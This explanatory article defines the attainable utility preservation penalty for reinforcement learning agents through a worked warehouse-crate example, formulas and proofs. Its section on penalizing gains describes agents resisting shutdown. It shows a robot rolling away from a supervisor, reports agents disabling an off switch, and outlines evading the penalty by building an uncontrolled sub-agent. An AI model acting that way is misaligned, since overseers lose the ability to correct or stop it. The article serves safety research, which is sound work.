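# The attainable utility preservation penalty: its formal definition

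## Background: rewards, attainable utility and the no-op action

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for keeping a reinforcement learning agent from causing side effects. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. AUP subtracts a penalty from that reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue certain other goals that it hasn't been given. Alex Turner proposed the penalty in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later gave simpler definitions.

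### The side-effect problem

The 2019 paper illustrates the problem with a robotic assistant in a factory. The robot's designers write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the robot does, and the robot learns whatever behavior scores highest. Suppose the function rewards finished widgets but leaves out an expensive machine beside the assembly line. If the quickest way to make the next widget involves knocking the machine over, the robot knocks it over. It does this without malfunctioning, because breaking the machine doesn't lower its reward and saving a second raises it slightly.

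A *side effect* is a change that the agent causes, the task does not require, and the reward does not account for. The *primary reward* is the reward function the designers give the agent, and it is *misspecified* when it differs from what they want. Misspecification is common even in games, where one would expect scoring to be easy to get right. Turner and colleagues cite an agent that was supposed to win a race but instead kept collecting checkpoint rewards.

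The designers could add the machine to the rule, but they would then have to add the paint, the conveyor belt, the workers and so on, with no obvious place to stop. The 2020 paper treats this as a version of the *frame problem*, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. Every action has many effects, and nobody can practically list all the bad ones. A reward function that captures everything the designers want from the robot in that factory may well exist, but they can't write it down.

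AUP is aimed at damage that remains after designers correct a badly written reward. A robot that goes to the wrong place because of such a reward does little lasting harm, since it will go to the right place once the reward is fixed. But if the robot has broken a machine, the machine stays broken under the new reward, and every goal that needed it has become harder to reach or impossible.

### States, actions and Q-values

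To define a penalty on lost ability, one first needs a number for ability. The standard setting is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of an environment that has five parts:

- a set of states *S*, the situations the environment can be in;
- a set of actions *A*, the things the agent can do;
- a transition function *T*, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state;
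- a reward function *R*, which gives the number *R(s, a)* for taking action *a* in state *s*;
- a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

At each time step, the agent observes the state and picks an action, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains that "Markov" means a state must record everything about the past that affects the future. A *policy* specifies, for each state, the action the agent takes or the probability of each action.

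The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. A reward of 1 is worth 1 now, γ one step later, γ² after two steps, and so on. When γ is close to 0, almost nothing counts except the present step, and distant rewards count more as γ approaches 1. Discounting also keeps totals finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever would otherwise add up to infinity, but the discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

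For a given reward function, the *optimal value* of a state, written *V\*(s)*, is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it follows the best possible policy from that state on. The *Q-value* of an action *a* is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes *a* now, whether or not that is the best choice, and acts optimally afterwards. The textbook's example is a hole of golf in which every stroke gives a reward of −1. The Q-value of using the driver from the tee is −3, because the best continuation after that first drive is another drive and then a putt.

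Q-values obey an equation that ties each step to the next:

$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q_R(s',a')\right]$$

The Q-value of taking action *a* in state *s* is the immediate reward plus γ times the Q-value of the best action in the next state. Since the next state *s′* may be random, 𝔼 denotes the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The subscript *R* indicates which reward function the Q-values are for, since the same action in the same state can have a high Q-value for one reward function and a low one for another.

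*Q* appears on both sides of this definition, but in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, exactly one set of Q-values satisfies the equation for every state and action. Computing these values exactly is impractical when there are too many states, as in backgammon, which has about 10²⁰. Agents therefore usually work with learned estimates, but the definitions of AUP refer to the exact Q-values.

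### A crate in an aisle

Turner and colleagues ran one of their tests on a small grid where a crate stands in the agent's way. If the agent heads straight for its goal, it pushes the crate into a corner, where the crate is permanently stuck. We can work out a simpler version by hand.

A crate on a floor mark in a warehouse aisle blocks a robot. The robot can *shove* the crate into a corner, where nothing can grip it again. It can *slide* the crate into an open bay, from which it can pull the crate back onto the mark in one step. It can also do nothing. The primary reward for clearing the aisle is 1 with a shove and 0.8 with a slide, which drains more of the battery. The robot can receive this reward only once, so the state must record both the crate's position and whether the robot has already received the reward. Let γ be 0.9.

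If the robot maximizes only the primary reward, it shoves the crate. Suppose, however, that workers take parts from the crate while it is on its mark. A different reward function, the *crate reward*, is 1 for every time step that begins with the crate on the mark and 0 for every other step. Nobody has given the robot this reward, but the Q-values for it are still well defined.

If the crate is on the mark and stays there, the crate reward is 1 at every step, so the optimal value of that state is 10. If the crate is in the bay, the best plan is to pull it back, which gives a reward of 0 in this step and leads to the state with value 10, so the optimal value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the crate is in the corner, the optimal value is 0. The equation then gives the Q-value of each action while the crate is still on its mark.

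| Action | Where the crate ends up | Primary reward | Q-value for the crate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | On the mark | 0 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Slide | In the bay | 0.8 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |
| Shove | In the corner | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |

### What an agent has and what it could attain

*Attainable utility* is Turner's name for optimal value, the highest expected discounted reward that an agent could get from its current state under a given reward function. *Towards a New Impact Measure* illustrates the idea with money. Attainable utility is like the additional dollars a person could get within a year by acting optimally, rather than the dollars already in their account.

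The crate example shows how much the reward the robot has collected can differ from the reward it could still attain. Every action in the table starts with the crate on its mark, so the robot has collected exactly 1 unit of crate reward by the end of the step, whichever action it picks. But it could still attain 10 if it did nothing, 9 if it slid the crate and 0 if it shoved it.

The Q-value of 9.1 in the table measures what the robot would get if it turned to the crate reward after sliding the crate into the bay. It doesn't predict what the robot will collect. A robot that carries on with its primary task will never pull the crate back, since the primary reward function gives no reward for that, so it would collect a crate reward of 0 even though the Q-value is still 9.1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes both papers, uses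 one symbol for the value of a reward function under the policy the agent follows and another for its value under the best policy for that reward, which is the kind of value shown in the table.

Attainable utility measures the agent's own ability to achieve goals, although people's goals are the ones at stake. In the 2018 post, Turner considers measuring what people can still achieve, but sets this aside as too complicated and uses the agent's attainable utilities as a proxy. The proxy looks reasonable in the factory, since a smashed machine is useless to both the robot and its owners. But the definition of an MDP doesn't guarantee that the agent's ability and people's ability always rise and fall together.

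### The no-op action

"Do nothing" in the table is an ordinary action that AUP requires. Turner and colleagues assume that the action set always includes a *no-op*, written ∅, in which the agent does nothing for one time step. In their grids, the agent can move up, down, left or right, or choose ∅.

The state may change even when the agent takes the no-op action ∅, because conveyor belts keep moving and people keep walking. The Q-value of ∅ by definition fixes only the first action, so it includes reward the agent can earn by acting later. In the crate example, *Q(s, ∅)* for the primary reward is 0.9, because the robot idles for one step, then shoves the crate and collects 1, discounted once for the delay.

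Assuming that a no-op action exists is harmless in a grid, where the designer can add one to the available actions. Some environments lack a no-op, and Turner lists them among the problems left for later work.

### Reward design as a repeated game

Designers usually revise a reward function after seeing the agent act on it and noticing a mistake. Turner and colleagues describe this as a game played in rounds. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent works out and follows an optimal policy for it, and the designers then correct the function. On this view, a good agent does well over the whole game, not just in the current round. Turner and colleagues measure this by the agent's *regret* for the correct reward function, which is how far its total reward falls short of what the best behavior would have earned, with both totals calculated under the reward function the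 designers were trying to write.

In a two-round version of the crate example, the robot starts with only the primary reward, so it shoves the crate and earns 1. The designers then find the workers standing at an empty mark and give the robot the crate reward for the second round. The new reward is correct but comes too late, because the robot can now earn at most 0. If it had slid the crate instead, it would have earned 0.2 less in the first round but could have earned 9 in the second.

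So the agent should stay able to serve the corrected reward. But nobody knows during round one what that reward will be, or the designers would have used it from the start. Turner and colleagues' solution rests on the observation that the ability to achieve one goal is often tied to the ability to achieve another, seemingly unrelated one. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, whatever the reason for the trip. A broken machine hinders the production of everything the factory might have made with it. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of more or less arbitrary goals may therefore stay able to pursue the correct one, without any information about which one that is. This is a conjecture about environments, and it could fail in a particular case, with the agent staying able to pursue every goal on its list but not the correct one.

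Turner later formalized the game. A human knows the true reward function and an assistant does not. The human reveals it in full at a random time step that does not depend on the assistant's actions, and until then the assistant cannot learn more about it. After this correction, the assistant should follow an optimal policy for the true reward. Turner proved that the expected score of any behavior before the correction splits into two parts. The first is the reward collected up to the correction, computed with the average of all the reward functions that might be true. The second is the attainable utility at the moment of correction, averaged over the same reward functions and discounted for the wait. If the correction never comes, only the average reward matters. The sooner the assistant expects the correction, the more immediate reward it should give up to keep its options open.

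Solving this game requires a probability for every reward function that might be the true one, and Turner concedes that designers would find those probabilities hard to specify too. AUP does not need them. The designers instead supply a short list of other reward functions, and AUP penalizes the agent for changing its attainable utility on any of them. The game motivates a penalty of this kind, but Turner did not derive AUP, or any other existing method, as the game's solution.

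## The penalty formula, term by term

To use AUP, the designers supply a finite *auxiliary set* of reward functions *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ alongside the primary reward *R*. The agent never has to pursue any of them. Writing *Q*ᵢ for the Q-values under *R*ᵢ, Turner and colleagues in 2019 defined the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* as

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

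and the reward that the agent then maximizes as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}(s)}\,\text{PENALTY}(s,a)$$

The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the penalty counts. SCALE(*s*) is a positive number that keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Its simplest form is the sum of the Q-values of doing nothing.

### Two Q-values and their difference

For an auxiliary reward *R*ᵢ, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the expected return under *R*ᵢ if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the best policy for *R*ᵢ from then on. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) is the expected return if the agent instead does nothing for one step in *s* and then follows the same policy. Any difference between the two values is therefore due to the first action.

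Both futures are hypothetical. By default, Turner and colleagues gave their agents 30 auxiliary rewards, so every action had 30 Q-values, each calculated as if the agent would then pursue only that auxiliary reward. No agent could do this for all 30. The calculations leave out both the primary reward and the penalty, so an imagined agent that pursues *R*ᵢ ignores everything else, like the factory robot that knocks over the machine.

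Subtracting *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) from *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) gives the change in attainable utility that the action causes. The difference is negative if the action leaves the agent less able to pursue *R*ᵢ than idling would, and positive if it leaves the agent more able. Any reward the two futures share cancels, such as the reward for the present step when *R*ᵢ depends only on the state.

All of these Q-values measure the agent's ability, as a stand-in for people's. Turner said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that convenience is a big part of the reason. The designers already know which actions the robot has, whereas a person's actions are hard to write down.

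### The crate with three auxiliary rewards

The crate can be at M (on its mark in the middle), L (in the bay to the left) or C (stuck in the corner). At M, the robot's actions are ∅, *left* (which slides the crate to L) and *corner* (which shoves it to C). At L, they are ∅ and *right* (which pulls the crate back to M).

Let the auxiliary set contain three reward functions. The *mark reward* is the crate reward from before. The *bay reward* pays 1 for every step that begins with the crate at L, and the *corner reward* does the same for C. None of them depends on whether the robot has collected its primary reward, so only the crate's position matters. With γ still at 0.9, the optimal values are as follows.

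| Optimal value | Crate at M | Crate at L | Crate at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark reward | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Bay reward | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Corner reward | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |

The same equation uses these to give the Q-values at M. Under the bay reward, sliding the crate left gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Doing nothing leaves the crate at M, and the robot can still slide it left on the next step, so the Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The other entries follow in the same way.

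| Auxiliary reward | *Q* of ∅ | *Q* of left | Change | *Q* of corner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 10 | 9.1 | −0.9 | 1 | −9 |
| Bay | 8.1 | 9 | +0.9 | 0 | −8.1 |
| Corner | 8.1 | 7.29 | −0.81 | 9 | +0.9 |
| **PENALTY** | | | **2.61** | | **18** |

The three Q-values for *left* are calculated with the robot doing something different after the slide in each case. Under the mark reward, it pulls the crate back at once and leaves it there. Under the bay reward, it never touches the crate again. Under the corner reward, it pulls the crate back and then shoves it into the corner, which takes three steps in all, so the value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The real robot will most likely leave the crate in the bay because it has finished its job. This is also the best policy for the bay reward, but the penalty for sliding would be 2.61 whatever the robot did next.

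Both gains in the table come from acting one step earlier. A robot that idles now can still slide the crate next time, so sliding at once only earns the bay reward sooner, raising its value from 8.1 to 9. Most of the penalty for *corner* comes from losing 9 under the mark reward and 8.1 under the bay reward, which is everything the robot could still have earned from those goals. This is why the penalty for the shove is about seven times the penalty for the slide, even though both actions move the crate by a single step. The shove gets a penalty of 18 without anyone having to tell the robot that corners are bad, and even though one of the three auxiliary rewards favors the corner.

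The penalty takes the absolute value of each difference before summing, so a gain on one goal can't offset a loss on another. Without the absolute values, the gain of 0.9 from sliding the crate would cancel the loss of 0.9, and the total would be −0.81.

The sum also has a geometric interpretation. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of methods for limiting an agent's impact, treat an action's Q-values as the coordinates of a point. Doing nothing is then the point (10, 8.1, 8.1), sliding is (9.1, 9, 7.29), and shoving is (1, 0, 9). The penalty is the *L*₁ distance between an action's point and the point for doing nothing, which is the sum of the absolute differences along each axis. Naiff and Goel divide this distance by SCALE and call the result a normalized distance.

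From the bay, the only action besides ∅ is to pull the crate back. This raises the Q-value for the mark reward by 0.9 and for the corner reward by 0.81, and lowers the Q-value for the bay reward by 0.9, so the penalty is again 2.61. Putting the crate back doesn't cancel the earlier penalty, because each step's comparison starts from the current state.

### Subtracting the penalty from the reward

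With the crate at M, the Q-values of doing nothing add up to 26.2, which serves as SCALE. If λ is 1, the formula gives these rewards:

- for doing nothing, 0, since an action compared with itself shows no change;
- for sliding the crate left, 0.8 − 2.61/26.2, or about 0.70;
- for shoving it into the corner, 1 − 18/26.2, or about 0.31.

The primary reward alone favored the shove by 0.2. After the subtraction, the slide is ahead by about 0.39.

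The agent maximizes the discounted sum of *R*_AUP over time, as it would with any reward function, so the penalty applies at every step. The robot slides the crate and then does nothing, which incurs no further penalty, so its total is 0.70. Waiting a step before sliding would reduce the total to 0.63.

The designers could have imposed a rule instead, such as a ban on any action that makes a state unreachable. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a rule using two tasks. In one, an agent has to cross a room with a vase on the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but the agent can walk around the vase, and it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict ban would rule out the omelette however much the designers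 wanted one. If a penalty is subtracted from the reward instead, a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the small gain from taking the shortest path doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

This also means that AUP penalizes the task itself. The robot's job is to move the crate, and it incurs a penalty of 2.61 even when it does so in the gentlest way available. The formula doesn't distinguish intended changes from unintended ones. The primary reward must outweigh the penalty for the changes that the task requires, and changes that earn no reward have nothing to offset their penalty.

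### Why gains count as well as losses

Penalizing losses is easy to justify, since the agent should stay able to pursue whatever reward function the designers eventually choose. Penalizing gains is harder to justify, because nobody seems worse off if the agent becomes better able to pursue the correct reward. Turner and colleagues admit that this part of the penalty looks confusing at first.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a family of penalties that differ in the function applied to each difference in value. One option is the absolute value, and another is a losses-only version that counts a decrease at its full size and an increase as zero. In the crate example, the losses-only version gives a penalty of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for the slide and 9 + 8.1 = 17.1 for the shove. The shove still gets a much larger penalty, so the example so far gives no reason to prefer one version to the other.

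Turner and colleagues give shutdown as the reason. The agent must stay able to pursue the corrected reward, but the designers must also stay able to make the correction, which may require switching the agent off. An agent that is off can't collect its primary reward, so an ordinary reward maximizer has an incentive to avoid being switched off, for instance by hiding in the factory.

Suppose a supervisor is reaching for the robot's switch while the crate is on its mark, and the robot has time for only one action. If it does nothing, it will be off from the next step on. If it rolls out of reach, it can deal with the crate afterwards. *Towards a New Impact Measure* models shutdown as a condition in which the agent can attain nothing under any goal, so the Q-values for doing nothing are 1, 0 and 0, where the 1 is the mark reward for the present step. The Q-values for rolling away are 10, 8.1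 and 8.1, as in the ordinary situation at M. All three differences are gains, so a penalty that counts only losses is 0, and the robot escapes because it can then clear the aisle a step later and collect its reward. AUP also counts gains, so its penalty for escaping is 9 + 8.1 + 8.1 = 25.2, which is more than the penalty for jamming the crate.

None of the three auxiliary rewards involves the switch or the supervisor, but the robot must be on to pursue almost any goal, so avoiding shutdown changes almost every auxiliary Q-value. The result doesn't depend much on how shutdown is modeled. If the mark reward went on counting while the robot was off, its two Q-values would both be 10, but the other two differences would still add up to 16.2. Timing matters more, because with a longer warning the Q-values for doing nothing would already reflect the robot's later escape, and the formula as it stands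 would give only a small penalty. Turner and colleagues deal with this by simulating several steps ahead.

The absolute value also penalizes decreases in Q-values. If nobody is reaching for the switch and the robot turns itself off, its Q-values fall from 10, 8.1 and 8.1 to 1, 0 and 0, and the penalty is again 25.2. Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself down, and penalizing both gains and losses achieves both aims. Penalizing only losses removes the incentive for self-shutdown but doesn't make the agent accept shutdown by others. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with losses-only penalties disabled an off switch in one of their tests.

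In the AXRP interview, Turner connects these two requirements. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing once corrected, the value of the true goal can fall only so far. Penalizing losses protects the robot's ability to do the right thing, while penalizing gains helps protect people's ability to correct it. This limit holds only to the extent that the robot's Q-values track what people could achieve.

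*Towards a New Impact Measure* had already given a broader argument for penalizing gains. Turner distinguishes two ways an action can have an impact. It can use up resources that other goals would have needed, which is an *opportunity cost*, or it can make the agent better at a wide range of goals, as acquiring resources does. Very different goals tend to call for the same intermediate steps, a tendency called *instrumental convergence*. Turner's example is an agent that improves an algorithm. A narrow improvement for the task at hand barely changes what the agent could do for other goals, whereas a powerful general-purpose optimization algorithm would help with nearly all of them. Since the penalty adds up changes over the whole auxiliary set, it is small for the narrow improvement and large for the general one.

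This reply explains why *some* gains should count, but the formula penalizes all of them. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing every difference can interfere with desirable changes more than penalizing only decreases would. Suppose the crate is already stuck in the corner, and a passing mechanic offers the robot, for this step only, a lever that could free it. If the robot does nothing, its Q-values are 0 for the mark reward, 0 for the bay reward and 10 for the corner reward. If it takes the lever, it can free the crate one step later and return it to M, so the first two Q-values rise to 8.1 and 7.29, and the third stays at 10. The penalty for taking the lever is 15.39, not far below the 18 for jamming the crate in the first place. A losses-only penalty would be 0. The formula doesn't distinguish between evading a supervisor and preparing to repair damage, because both leave the robot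 able to do more than it otherwise could.

The penalty on gains is also easier to avoid than the penalty on losses. Naiff and Goel report an analysis of agents that build other agents. The penalty depends only on the first agent's Q-values, so that agent could build a second one and let it acquire power that the first would have been penalized for acquiring itself. The first agent would have to leave the second uncontrolled, because otherwise its actions would count as the first agent's. Building a second agent doesn't avoid the penalty on losses in this way, because the first agent's own abilities would still have fallen.

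Even the half of the penalty that counts losses can miss harm when the robot is about to be switched off. Suppose the supervisor will switch the robot off after this step whatever the robot does, and the robot is close enough to shove the crate first. Its Q-values will be 1, 0 and 0 with or without the shove, so the penalty for jamming the crate is 0, even though the loss to the workers is the same.

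### Learning the Q-values and the penalty together

A standard method for estimating Q-values is *Q-learning*, in which the agent keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action, and corrects an entry each time it tries that action. Turner and colleagues run this method on *n* + 1 tables at once, one for each auxiliary reward and one for *R*_AUP. Whenever action *a* takes the agent from state *s* to state *s′*, it goes through the auxiliary rewards one by one and then through *R*_AUP, and does the same two things for each:

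$$Q' = R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$$

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\left(Q'-Q_i(s,a)\right)$$

The first line computes a new estimate *Q′* from the reward for this step and the highest current Q-value for the next state. The second line moves the old estimate toward the new one. The *learning rate* α, a number above 0 and at most 1, determines how far the old estimate moves. With α = 1, which Turner and colleagues used, the new estimate replaces the old one.

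The maximum in the first line uses the best next action according to *R*ᵢ, whichever action the agent actually takes next. The agent can therefore learn how well it could pursue each auxiliary reward without acting to pursue it, and a single step of experience can update all the tables. It does need to try every action often enough. In the experiments, the agent moved at random for the first 4,000 episodes. For the other 2,000, it explored at random a fifth of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest Q-value for *R*_AUP.

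The table for *R*_AUP differs from the others because the reward for the same action in the same state changes while the agent is learning. The auxiliary rewards are fixed functions, but *R*_AUP contains the auxiliary Q-values, and the agent has only its current estimates of those.

The crate example shows how much the penalty can change as the robot learns. Let α be 1, and suppose the robot has learned everything it can from doing nothing, sliding left and pulling right, but has never shoved the crate into the corner. All its estimates for the corner reward are still 0. After the first shove, its estimates for that action are 1, 0 and 0, compared with 10, 8.1 and 0 for doing nothing, so the penalty is 17.1. The robot then sits beside the jammed crate long enough to learn that this state is worth 10 under the corner reward. In a later episode, the crate is back on its mark and the robot shoves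 it again. Its estimate for the shove under the corner reward rises to 9, but its estimate for doing nothing is still 0 because it hasn't idled at M since the first shove. The penalty is now 9 + 8.1 + 9 = 26.1. The next time the robot does nothing at M, it corrects that estimate to 8.1, so the penalty for a third shove is 18, the exact value.

Turner and colleagues prove that such fluctuations die out under the usual conditions for Q-learning, so the *R*_AUP table also converges. An agent can also learn the tables one after the other. In the experiments for *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the table-based agent first learned the auxiliary Q-values, then combined the changes in them with the observed reward.

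In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues also split the process into stages, but they used neural networks instead of tables because their environments had billions of states. In the main version, the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and Turner and colleagues used the resulting data to build a single auxiliary reward. The agent then trained a network for a million steps to estimate the Q-values for that reward. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on *R*_AUP while the auxiliary network stayed fixed, so the reward for a given action changed only because the researchers gradually raised λ. The fixed estimates replaced the exact Q-values in the definition, so any error left in the network after its million steps remained in the penalty until the end of training.

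## Mathematical properties of the penalty

### Distance between outcomes

In 2019, Turner and colleagues introduced the *L*₁ distance that Naiff and Goel describe, in which each point corresponds to an action. If the auxiliary rewards depend only on the state, each point can correspond to a state instead.

Write *s*ₐ for the state that follows action *a* and *s*∅ for the state that follows the no-op. Since a state-based reward for the present step cancels, the difference between the two Q-values is

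$$Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)=\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V_i^*(s_a)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[V_i^*(s_\varnothing)\right]\right)$$

Each term of the penalty is γ times a difference in expected next-state value. With the coordinates in the order mark, bay, corner, the crate's three positions correspond to the points M = (10, 9, 9), L = (9, 10, 8.1) and C = (0, 0, 10). The distance from M to L, summed over the coordinates, is 1 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.9, so with γ = 0.9 the penalty for the slide is 2.61. The distance from M to C is 20, so the penalty for the shove is 18. Distance is the same in both directions, so pulling the crate back from the bay incurs the same penalty as sliding it there.

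In this form, the penalty depends on an action only through the probability of each next state. Two actions with the same probabilities get the same penalty, and an action with the same probabilities as idling gets none. The 2019 definition also allows auxiliary rewards that depend on the action, which add the term *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *R*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) to the equation. For example, if an auxiliary reward decreased with battery use, a robot would receive a penalty for spinning its wheels on the spot.

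When an action has a random result, the formula averages over the possible next states before it takes the absolute value. Suppose a clumsy push sends the crate into the bay with probability 10/19 and jams it in the corner with probability 9/19. Under the corner reward, the expected value is (10 × 8.1 + 9 × 10)/19 = 9, the same as if the crate were left on its mark, so this reward adds nothing to the penalty. The other two rewards bring the penalty to 8.1. Averaging the penalties for a guaranteed slide into the bay and a guaranteed shove into the corner, with the same odds, would give 9.9. Turner proves in the thesis that the distance between two gambles never exceeds the average distance between their possible results, so the penalty for a risky action can be lower than that average but never higher.

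### Averaging over all rewards

The thesis also defines a distance that does not depend on a particular list of auxiliary rewards. Take a probability distribution 𝒟 over reward functions with values between 0 and 1, and let Δ and Δ′ be two *outcomes*, each a set of probabilities for the next state. The *attainable utility distance* between them is

$$d(\Delta,\Delta')=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\Delta}\left[V_R^*(s)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\Delta'}\left[V_R^*(s')\right]\right|$$

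The distribution 𝒟 must be continuous, so no single reward function can have positive probability. Drawing each state's reward independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1 satisfies this. If the designers draw their auxiliary rewards from 𝒟 and average the absolute differences, the penalty is a random-sample estimate of γ times this distance. The thesis bounds the estimate's likely error for a given sample size.

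A *metric* is a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions, is never longer than a detour, and is zero only between a thing and itself. For the attainable utility distance, the first three properties follow directly from the absolute value. The last needs a separate argument, because an average could in principle be zero even when the two things differ.

Turner's argument fixes a policy and counts the steps the agent spends in each state when it follows that policy from a given outcome, with later steps discounted. The value of the outcome under that policy is the sum of each state's count multiplied by its reward. Two different outcomes always produce different counts, because the counts determine where the agent started. Subtracting the discounted visits that arrive from earlier states from a state's count leaves the probability of starting in that state.

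Two different outcomes have the same value only if a weighted average of some states' rewards exactly equals a weighted average of others'. Under a continuous distribution, each such equality has probability zero, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies to check. Almost every reward function therefore gives the two outcomes different values, and the average difference is positive.

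If only identical outcomes are at distance zero, then every action that changes the probabilities of the next state is penalized, however harmless the change. AUP is therefore usable only if harmless changes get small penalties.

### What a finite list can miss

A finite auxiliary set still gives a distance that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but two different outcomes can be at distance zero. Suppose the crate is stuck in the corner and the robot has an extra action that crushes it. If the auxiliary set contains only the mark and bay rewards, the stuck crate and the crushed crate are both worth 0 under each reward. The penalty for crushing the crate is therefore 0, even though a worker with a crowbar might have freed it. Adding the corner reward raises the penalty to 9, because the robot gives up a value of 10 from the next step on, discounted by one step.

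Averaging over all rewards detects this case. Let *u* be the reward per step while the crate is stuck and *w* the reward per step once it is crushed, both drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

- If *u* is larger, the robot does best to leave the crate alone. The two states are worth 10*u* and 10*w*, so crushing the crate loses 10(*u* − *w*).
- If *w* is larger, the robot does best to crush the crate at once. The stuck crate is then worth *u* + 9*w*, so having it crushed already gains only *w* − *u*.

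Averaged over all draws, the option lost for good contributes 10/6 to the distance and the option gained one step early contributes 1/6, for a total of about 1.83. Losing an option for good therefore counts ten times as much as gaining the same option one step early.

By Turner's argument, even one reward function drawn from a continuous distribution gives any two particular outcomes different values with probability 1. The risk of a real change getting zero penalty therefore comes mostly from hand-picked rewards that don't depend on some part of the state. But a random draw can still give two outcomes nearly equal values. If *u* is 0.50 and *w* is 0.49, for example, crushing the crate changes the value by only 0.1.

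When there are too few auxiliary rewards, some different gambles must have the same values. A gamble over three crate positions has two free probabilities, so the value for a single auxiliary reward can't distinguish all such gambles. For example, if the corner reward were the only auxiliary reward, the clumsy push with odds of 10 to 9 would get a penalty of 0.

### Why reversible changes get small penalties

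In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues prove a bound that ties the penalty to reversibility. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that an agent in either of two states, *s* and *s′*, can be certain of reaching the other within *k* steps. Then for every such reward function,

$$\left|V_R^*(s)-V_R^*(s')\right|\le\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof needs only one idea, which is that an agent in the worse state can always travel to the better one.

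1. Let *s′* be the state with the higher attainable utility. From *s*, the agent can travel to *s′* and then act optimally.
2. At worst, it collects nothing on the way and arrives after *k* steps, so *V\*(s)* is at least γ^*k* × *V\*(s′)*.
3. The difference is therefore at most (1 − γ^*k*) × *V\*(s′)*.
4. No attainable utility can exceed 1/(1 − γ), the total for a reward of 1 at every step. Substituting this for *V\*(s′)* gives the bound.

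If *s* is the better state, the same steps work with the two states swapped. The table gives the bound for the crate's discount factor, the one used in the 2020 experiments and the default in the 2019 experiments.

| Steps needed to get back, *k* | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 31.7 | 82.6 |
| Ceiling with no way back | 10 | 33.3 | 250 |

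The bound applies to state values, so each term of the penalty is at most γ times the figure in the table. The states with the crate on its mark and with the crate in the bay are one step apart in both directions, so each auxiliary reward can add at most 0.9 to the penalty for sliding. The actual terms are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81. There is no way back from the corner, so only the ceiling applies, and each reward can add at most 0.9 × 10 = 9. The term for the mark reward equals this maximum.

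The discount factor determines how sharply AUP separates the two kinds of change. At γ = 0.996, the penalty for the shove is about 167 times the penalty for the slide, compared with seven times at γ = 0.9, because a one-step delay barely reduces the value the agent can attain, while the shove still removes all the value that depended on the crate. Similarly, Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors produced a substantial penalty for merely moving in their grids. In the grid with the crate, agents did best at about 0.996 and worse closer to 1, which Turner and colleagues attribute to the additional experience needed to learn the auxiliary Q-values.

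One direction of the proof also shows that an action can raise an attainable utility by no more than the utility lost to the delay if the agent idles first and then reaches the same state. This is why the shove, though irreversible, adds only 0.9 under the corner reward. The same limit explains why the penalty for evading shutdown is small when the warning is longer. If the supervisor is two steps away from the switch instead of one, the penalty for rolling away at once falls from 25.2 to 1.62.

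The bound's condition applies to the whole state, which makes it stricter than it looks. Sliding the crate also permanently changes the record of whether the robot has collected its primary reward. The bound covers the slide only because the three auxiliary rewards ignore that record. If the auxiliary rewards were random functions of the full state, finishing the task would itself count as an irreversible change, and its penalty could be large.

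An irreversible choice can also have a small penalty, because the penalty responds to lost ability and the choice may barely reduce what the agent can do. Turner bounds the distance between two outcomes by how much the agent's later visits to states can differ. Suppose the robot passes a pillar on the left or on the right in a one-way aisle, and both routes lead to the same spot on the following step. The robot can't go back, but the routes differ for only one step, so no reward function between 0 and 1 can make their values differ by more than 1.

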